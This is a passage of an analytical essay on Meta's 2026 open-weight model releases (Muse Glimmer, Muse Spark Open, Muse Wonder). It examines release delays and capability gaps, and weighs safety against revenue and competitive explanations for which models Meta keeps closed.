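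Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. He still criticises the licence's complexity, because no court has tested its terms and a cautious company may choose a model with simpler ones. Meta only partly carried out the plan Axios reported in April. It released a version of Muse Spark that anyone can download, but the licence would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

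### How long the weights took

Only one large model in this record appeared first in a closed version and later in an open one. Glimmer can be compared, more loosely, with the closed model Meta distilled it from.

| Open model | Closed model it came from | Closed launch | Open release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | No closed release | – | 5 April 2025 | None |
| Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark, through distillation | 8 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 | 124 days |
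| Muse Spark Open | Muse Spark 1.2 | About 5 August 2026 | 15 October 2026 | About 71 days |

The delay for Muse Spark Open is longer, at 190 days, if the count starts in April, when Meta first spoke of opening a version of Muse Spark. It's also reasonable to count from the release of Maverick, the last large model Meta had opened, which gives 558 days, or about 18 months.

The 71-day wait for open weights was short, although it may seem long beside Zuckerberg's warning in August about delays of even a month. Developers who waited got nearly the same model that Meta had been selling. A single case can't establish a schedule, though. Meta had not published the weights of the original Muse Spark or version 1.1 before it released Muse Spark Open. That did little harm, since version 1.2 was newer. When Muse Spark Open came out, version 1.3 was 43 days old and its weights were still private.

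### How far the open models trail

The delay doesn't measure the distance between Meta's best open model and its best closed one, because Meta keeps improving the closed models while developers wait. One way to express that distance is to ask how long Meta has been offering something better than its best open model:

lag = today's date − the date when Meta first offered a better closed model.

Meta's open models did not lag behind its closed ones until 8 April 2026, because Llama 4 was the best model Meta offered in any form. The lag began that day with the release of Muse Spark. Glimmer didn't end it in August, since it was weaker than the April version of Muse Spark, and by 14 October the lag had reached 189 days. The next day, Muse Spark Open cut it to 43 days, counting from the launch of version 1.3 and ignoring the one index point the open model had lost.

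Forty-three days understates the difference in ability, because Meta made a lot of progress in that time. Muse Wonder followed version 1.3 about six weeks later. Lambert ranked it behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. So in the same week, Meta's best closed model was close to the leading closed models, while its best open model was behind several Chinese open models.

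Benchmarks may also hide part of the gap. When Meta introduced Muse Wonder, it compared Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3, running both with different amounts of computing time. One group of tasks represented those Meta had concentrated on in the later stages of training, and the other contained tasks it had not targeted. Both models improved on the untargeted tasks with more time, but Wonder Full did better on them than its score on the targeted tasks would have predicted, based on version 1.3's results.

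Meta attributes this advantage to the larger and stronger base models behind the Wonder series. If that is right, a developer who compares Muse Spark Open with Muse Wonder on popular benchmarks will underestimate how much better the closed model is at unusual work. Fine-tuning the open model on a few targeted tasks wouldn't close that part of the gap either, because that would take a stronger base model, and Meta has not published one comparable to those behind Wonder.

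### The best model, an older one or a smaller one

Meta has opened all three kinds of model since April 2025. Llama 4 Maverick was its best finished model at the time, Glimmer was a smaller model, and Muse Spark Open was an older one with extra safety training. Glimmer and Muse Spark Open came out after Meta began releasing its best models as closed products. Since that change, Meta has not opened a model that was its best when it released the weights.

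In each of these cases Meta also had a stronger model. When it published Llama 4, it had Behemoth, which was unfinished but stronger according to Meta's own reported scores. It had Muse Spark 1.2 when it published Glimmer, and Muse Wonder when it published Muse Spark Open. The largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, was the last open model Meta published without having announced a stronger one.

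The Muse releases fit Wang's rule, but they aren't enough to tell whether Meta will open every model it has surpassed or only some. Muse Wonder will be a better test than Muse Spark 1.2 because it was among the world's most capable models when Meta launched it. A 71-day delay would mean releasing its weights around 22 December 2026. If Wang's rule holds, Meta will keep them private at least until it has a stronger model.

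## Whether safety or business better explains what Meta withholds

Muse Wonder is probably the most dangerous model Meta has launched, and the one customers would pay most to use and competitors could learn most from. Meta would have kept its weights private whether it was worried about safety, revenue or its rivals. The same is true of most developers' best models, so we can't infer the company's motive from Wang's rule that Meta does not open its strongest models.

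Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Wang cited security and performance. Security is a safety reason. Performance is harder to interpret, because a model works no worse when other people have copies of it, but it makes sense as a business reason if Wang was thinking of Meta's lead over competitors.

### Three explanations for the same decisions

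Meta explained the release of Muse Spark Open roughly as the result of a safety rule, under which it publishes a model unless the published version would cross one of its risk thresholds. The timing of its other decisions gives this explanation some support. Most critics thought Llama 3.1 safe enough to publish, and Meta published it. Muse Spark was the first main model that Meta launched closed, and Meta had rated it high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. In its April 2026 report, Meta found the remaining risk acceptable for deployment "within Meta AI", its own service, where it could use protections that a downloader could leave out. Meta also gave the model extra safety training before opening version 1.2, which a company that cared only about sales would have had less reason to do.

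If revenue determined what Meta withholds, Meta would close any model it could sell. Zuckerberg described something like this in April 2024, when he told Patel that publishing a model would be a harder decision once it became "more of the product itself". Fortune (2025) explained that most leading laboratories keep their models private for commercial reasons, since rivals can copy, fine-tune or commoditise what a company publishes. Fortune considered Meta different because Zuckerberg had said that its business didn't rely on selling access to its models, but Meta started selling access a year later.

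Meta also has a greater need for the money. PPC Land reported that Meta spent $31.08 billion on capital projects in the second quarter of 2026, up from $17.01 billion a year earlier, and had $784 million of free cash flow. Selling AI models could make a difference even if it earned far less than advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion that quarter. Revenue equal to 1 per cent of that would be about $594 million a quarter, or three quarters of the free cash flow, before the cost of running the models. Meta's cash flow is low because it has chosen to invest so heavily, so it is probably under pressure to earn a return rather than in financial trouble.

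Under the competitive rule, a company opens its models when it is behind and closes them when it is ahead. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta's return to openness that August might be an attempt to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A company that trails loses little by publishing its weights and can win over developers. According to CNN's *Meta just picked a side in a big debate over the future* (2026), companies that offer open models can become indispensable to the businesses that build on them.

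A company with a leading model has more to lose by releasing its weights. In 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that opening a model would not give away a massive advantage. In the 2026 letter, published by Meta, he wrote that competitors copy innovations within months and that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Both statements can be true, but the second is a good argument for keeping the weights private while the advantage lasts.

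The competitive rule fits Meta's decisions better if Meta compares its models with the best model anyone can download. The rule fails if the comparison is with the leading closed models, because Meta closed Muse Spark in April 2026 even though, as *Life After Llama* reported, it fell short in coding and agentic work. On one general index, Muse Spark trailed only three closed models, so it was ahead of the open models. By the time Meta promised to open version 1.2, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which was stronger. Wang said version 1.3 was ahead of every Chinese model, and Meta kept it closed.

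That is a surprisingly good fit, but a rule can easily fit a handful of decisions when one chooses the comparison afterwards. The revenue rule would also have predicted most of these decisions. Customers have little reason to pay Meta for a model that is worse than a free one, so Meta can charge most when it is furthest ahead of competing open models.

### Where the predictions differ

| Situation | Safety rule | Revenue rule | Competitive rule |
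|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model that sells well and leads all open models | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Safe model that sells well and leads all open models | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Dangerous model that earns little and trails open rivals | Closed | Open | Open |
| Meta launches a better model, and the older one is as dangerous as before | No change | Open once sales have moved to the new model | Open once an open rival has caught up |

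Meta's framework is weaker than the safety rule in this table. Meta considers models rated moderate or lower to be safe for "broad deployment", but its rules still allow it to withhold one for commercial reasons, in which case safety would not explain the decision.

The two middle rows of the table are the useful ones for deciding between the explanations. If Meta withheld a model it had found safe to publish, that would support the business explanations. The strongest support for the safety explanation would be a dangerous model that Meta kept closed even though doing so hurt its own interests.

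### A safe model that Meta kept closed

Nobody outside Meta can point to a clear case of safety or business deciding what it withholds, because Meta has not published a risk rating for the open release of any large model that it then withheld. It rated the first Muse Spark as moderate risk or lower after safeguards, but that rating covered only a closed service. Llama 4 Behemoth seems to have stayed private because it was disappointing.

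Either safety or business could explain the ten weeks between Muse Spark 1.2's launch and the release of its weights. Nolan described it on 10 August as Meta's most advanced model on the market, and Meta was already planning to open it. Meta may have spent those weeks on the extra safety training, but it also kept selling access and launched two stronger series of models before it published the weights.

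The order of events fits the safety rule less well. Meta announced that it would open version 1.2 about two months before it reported that the open version had met its thresholds. It may already have had encouraging test results, but it seems more likely that Meta decided to release the model and then worked to make it safe enough than that it waited for a rating before deciding.

The closest case is Muse Spark 1.3. PyTorch reported that it has the same base model as Muse Spark Open, so the two differ in their later training. That training could have made version 1.3 more dangerous, particularly if used for hacking. But the tests that Meta's framework requires for an open release include training the model to do dangerous tasks. If Meta's testers did this thoroughly for Muse Spark Open, they have already examined what such training can do to the shared base model.

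Meta would then find it hard to argue that the base model is safe in the hands of people who want to retrain it for attacks, but that a version Meta retrained for ordinary work is too dangerous to publish. It could reply that few attackers have its computing power or engineers, which is true of most criminals but less so of foreign governments. Alternatively, the tests of Muse Spark Open may not have been very thorough, in which case the problem is that Meta released it.

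Meta hasn't made that argument, however. When it launched version 1.3 in September, it had not decided whether to publish the weights, as Constantin reported, and it didn't cite a risk finding as the reason for waiting. On the day Meta launched its next model, Muse Wonder, Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that the company hadn't said whether it would publish those weights either. Wang answered a few days later by describing a general practice for Meta's most advanced technology, without citing a rating.

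A practice like that can be reasonably defended on safety grounds. People know least about the newest and strongest model, so a developer might want to watch how customers use it before releasing its weights, which can't be undone. But if that were Meta's reason, one would expect it to say what it hoped to learn and what result would change its mind.

### A dangerous model that it would have paid to open

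The first Muse Spark is the best candidate for a model that Meta withheld for safety reasons. In April 2026, Meta had good business reasons to release its weights. Developers who had built on Llama had waited a year for a new model, and Meta did not yet have a paid interface whose sales an open release would reduce. The model also trailed its closed rivals in coding, the work developers most often pay for. But Meta had rated its chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards, and it kept the weights private.

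There isn't strong evidence that the rating led Meta to withhold the weights, and so to give up something valuable for safety. Publishing them in April would have damaged the business Meta started only three months later, when it began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1, because it couldn't have taken the weights back. At launch, Meta also said it hoped to open later versions. It did not present the model as too dangerous to publish, though it could have cited its own rating to do so.

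Later events point the other way. In July, Meta could not rule out a high rating for Muse Spark 1.1 in two areas before safeguards were applied. Within about five weeks it had promised to publish the weights of 1.1's successor, and by October it had done so. Unless the new model was less capable in those areas, its safety depended on protections that people could try to remove. The extra training may prove hard to undo. Meta promised a full evaluation report for Muse Spark Open, and testing a deliberately retrained version in that report would largely settle the matter.

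The record contains no clear-cut case of either motive, but on balance business explains better than safety which models Meta withholds and when it opens them. Meta has closed the models that lead the open competition and that it can sell, and Wang's practice follows a model's rank, which changes whenever Meta launches a better one. Safety seems to affect how Meta releases a model, through filters, monitoring and extra training, and it may well have contributed to the closure in April. But no published decision shows Meta giving up a profitable release because of a risk rating.

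### Weighing gains, revenue and harm

In practice, Meta probably doesn't follow any one of these rules alone. A simple way to combine them is to say that Meta should publish a model, from its own point of view, if

*E* > *R* + *wH*.

*E* is the ecosystem gain, meaning what Meta earns or saves because other people build tools for the model, improve it and get used to Meta's technology. *R* is the profit Meta loses because customers run the weights themselves or pay another company to do so. *H* is the additional expected harm to everyone from publication, calculated as the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage. The weight *w* is the share of *H* that Meta treats as its own cost.

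The weight *w* matters because the victims of a pandemic bear most of the damage, while the company might face lawsuits, fines and the loss of its reputation. A manager who cares about those victims will use a higher *w* than the law requires, and one under pressure from investors may use a lower one.

In a hypothetical case, publishing a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Meta counts a fifth of that harm, or $200 million, and expects to gain $400 million from the ecosystem. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what happens as Meta's business changes.

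| | No paid access | Meta sells access | A better model has replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem gain, *E* | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Lost revenue, *R* | 50 | 300 | 80 |
| Expected harm, *H* | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harm that Meta counts, *wH* | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Net gain from publishing | 150 | −100 | 120 |
| Decision | Publish | Keep closed | Publish |

The model is equally dangerous in every column, but Meta would release the weights while it had nothing to sell, withhold them when customers began to pay, and release them again once those customers had moved to something better. An outsider who saw only the middle column might think Meta withheld the weights out of caution.

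A safety rule would produce a different result. If Meta refused to publish any model with an expected harm above $500 million, it would keep this one closed throughout, because none of the changes affects *H*. It would also keep the model closed if it counted the whole $1 billion of harm. The safety and business explanations therefore differ in whether Meta treats the harm as a limit or as one cost among several, and in how much of that cost it expects to bear.

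### What the paid interface changed

The change from the first column to the second came on 9 July 2026, when Meta opened the Meta Model API, which lets other companies' software send requests to Muse Spark 1.1 for a fee. Meta had never charged for one of its models before, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Says Its First Pay-to-Use AI Model Outperforms Google* (2026), and Zuckerberg said the pricing would be "very aggressive and attractive". Bonggolto's *Meta thinks its newer, cheaper AI is the best way to beat* (2026) put the price at about a quarter of what the top providers charged.

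The low price weakens Meta's business reason to withhold the weights in one way and strengthens it in another. Meta presumably makes less on each request than a more expensive seller would, so it loses less when a customer leaves. But it is also easier to undercut. In *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, Meta advertised how much performance the model delivers for its cost. If the weights were public, a hosting company could offer the same performance without having to recover what Meta spent on training.

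The revenue rule can explain why Meta withheld Muse Spark in April only if *R* includes future sales. Meta had no paid interface then, so on current sales alone the invented numbers imply that it should have published the model. But once Meta expected to charge developers in July, it had reason to act in April as if it were already doing so. Counting future sales makes the rule harder to test, because a supporter can always say that Meta was planning ahead.

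Meta can also use a licence to reduce its losses from publishing. Suppose the ecosystem gain in the last column were only $250 million. Publishing would cost Meta $280 million in lost revenue and counted harm, more than the gain, so Meta would keep the model closed. If fees from hosting companies brought back $40 million, the cost would fall to $240 million and Meta would gain by publishing. The terms for Muse Spark Open, which require larger hosting companies to reach an agreement with Meta, are what one would expect from a company making this calculation. Kitson adds that Meta is a substantial investor in Nebius, one of the companies hosting the model. Glimmer, which people can run on their own computers and for which Meta could charge little, has a licence with no such condition.

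If licence fees allow Meta to publish a useful model that it would otherwise have withheld, most people are better off. But the fees don't reduce the expected harm from releasing a model, and they could equally lead Meta to publish a dangerous one.

Zuckerberg's plans for paid users suggest that Meta's commercial reason for closing models might weaken in time. In the 2026 letter, he proposes to set the price of extra computing power through a continuous auction. If Meta earned most of its income by selling scarce computing power, it would lose less revenue by publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded them would still need computing power to run the model. For now, however, Meta attracts customers by having a better model than the free ones.

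### When open rivals are close behind

CNN reported that some experts say open-weight models tend to lag behind the most advanced closed ones, but Zuckerberg's account of how fast competitors copy one another suggests a lag of months rather than years. Suppose the best open model is three months behind the best closed ones in general ability and six months behind in hacking.

Rivals can catch up sooner in some skills than in others. A developer estimating how long it can keep a dangerous skill out of circulation should therefore give more weight to rivals' lag in that skill than to a general score.

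A close rival makes publishing more attractive to Meta for two reasons. Customers who can download something as good will pay less for Meta's model, so *R* falls. An attacker can also use the rival's model, so Meta can argue that its own release adds little to *H*, as long as it measures harm against what people can already get. A safety rule that takes rivals into account can therefore look much like a competitive one, and the choice of baseline for measuring harm matters a great deal.

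The case against withholding is that it accomplishes very little under these conditions. If Meta keeps a model closed and a Chinese laboratory publishes an equal one three months later, the safety benefit lasts three months at most, and developers build their products on the Chinese model. Zuckerberg makes a version of this argument in the 2026 letter when he warns against delaying American releases. He also opposes restricting access to foreign open models, so he isn't counting on the government to block foreign competitors.

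The reply is that a few months can be worth a lot to defenders. Suppose that owners who have early access to a strong closed model repair half of their remaining vulnerable systems every *T* months. After a delay of *g* months, the share still vulnerable is

2<sup>−*g*/*T*</sup>.

If *T* is two months, a three-month delay leaves about 35 per cent of systems open to attack, and a six-month delay leaves 12.5 per cent. Someone who then obtains an equally capable open model will find far fewer targets. Zuckerberg accepts much of this reasoning, since he wants the government to receive unfinished models early and use them to repair critical systems.

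Biological defence is slower than defence against hacking. If it took two years to halve the population's exposure to a new pathogen, 84 per cent of that exposure would remain after a six-month delay. A short delay therefore does much more good against hacking than against a pandemic, unless countries use the time for measures that work quickly, such as controls on dangerous materials.

The size of the gap also depends partly on what companies like Meta publish. Kitson reports that Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and sees that as good. Their use of it may help American technology become the standard, but the release also gives rival laboratories a strong model to study and build on. If every developer publishes because someone else will do so in three months, their releases can together shorten the gap, which gives each of them a better excuse to publish the next model.

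### Whether Meta would keep a promise to close

Meta can easily keep a dangerous model closed while it is well ahead of open competitors, because that is also when it can charge the most. The promise to withhold such a model becomes harder to keep once a free rival has caught up, because Meta is then earning less from the model and losing developers, and withholding it seems to protect fewer people. At that point the safety promise requires Meta to act against its business interests, which is when I would least expect a company to keep it without outside pressure.

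Muse Wonder could provide a test fairly soon. Lambert ranked it close to the best closed models when Meta launched it on 12 October. If open models trail closed ones by three months, someone will publish an open model about as good by mid-January 2027. If the lag in hacking is six months, and Muse Wonder is as strong there as other leading closed models, open models will not match its hacking ability until mid-April. For about three months, Muse Wonder would have lost much of its commercial advantage, but its weights could still give attackers abilities that open models lacked. The business explanations predict that Meta would lean towards releasing the weights in that period. Under a safety rule, Meta would keep them closed, or first show that a retrained version would not greatly help an attacker.

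Even that test could be inconclusive. Meta might keep Muse Wonder closed because Meta's next models share the same foundation, just as it may be protecting version 1.3's training now. A public explanation would help, especially if Meta identified the risk and said what would have to change before it published the weights.

### Too closed, or not closed enough

Some of Meta's critics worry mainly that it will withhold too much. Engadget suspected it would in 2025, after Zuckerberg's second letter. Fortune (2026) reported that Matt Lane of Fight for the Future called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but agreed with him that open-source AI is important. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also supports open weights. CNN noted that he and Zuckerberg both expect them to speed up innovation, and Nvidia sells the chips that most open-weight models run on.

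A company can support the right to publish weights and still decide that its own are worth more if kept private. PPC Land reported that 77 firms signed a letter supporting openness in July 2026, during a dispute over restrictions on open-weight models. Meta signed it, as did Google and OpenAI, which keep their own best models private.

Other critics expect Meta to publish too much. In 2024, Andrea Miotti of Control AI told Time that Zuckerberg's letter was part of a wider trend of technology leaders refusing to take responsibility for the damage their AI might cause, "including catastrophic outcomes". That criticism seemed exaggerated when Meta released Llama 3.1. It is more serious now that Meta has released the weights of a successor to models that it had rated as high risk before safeguards, or could not rule out rating that way.

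Both groups could be right. A company that decides mainly on business grounds will keep some harmless models closed because they sell, and will open some dangerous ones because they don't. *Beyond the Binary* proposes matching levels of access to levels of risk and basing openness on demonstrated safety rather than "ideology, precedent, or commercial pressure". Meta could partly do this by publishing an open-release rating for every large model, including those it keeps closed. If Muse Spark 1.3 passed, people who wanted the weights would know that safety wasn't the reason Meta withheld them. If it failed, Meta would have to explain why a model built on the same foundation had been safe enough to release openly.
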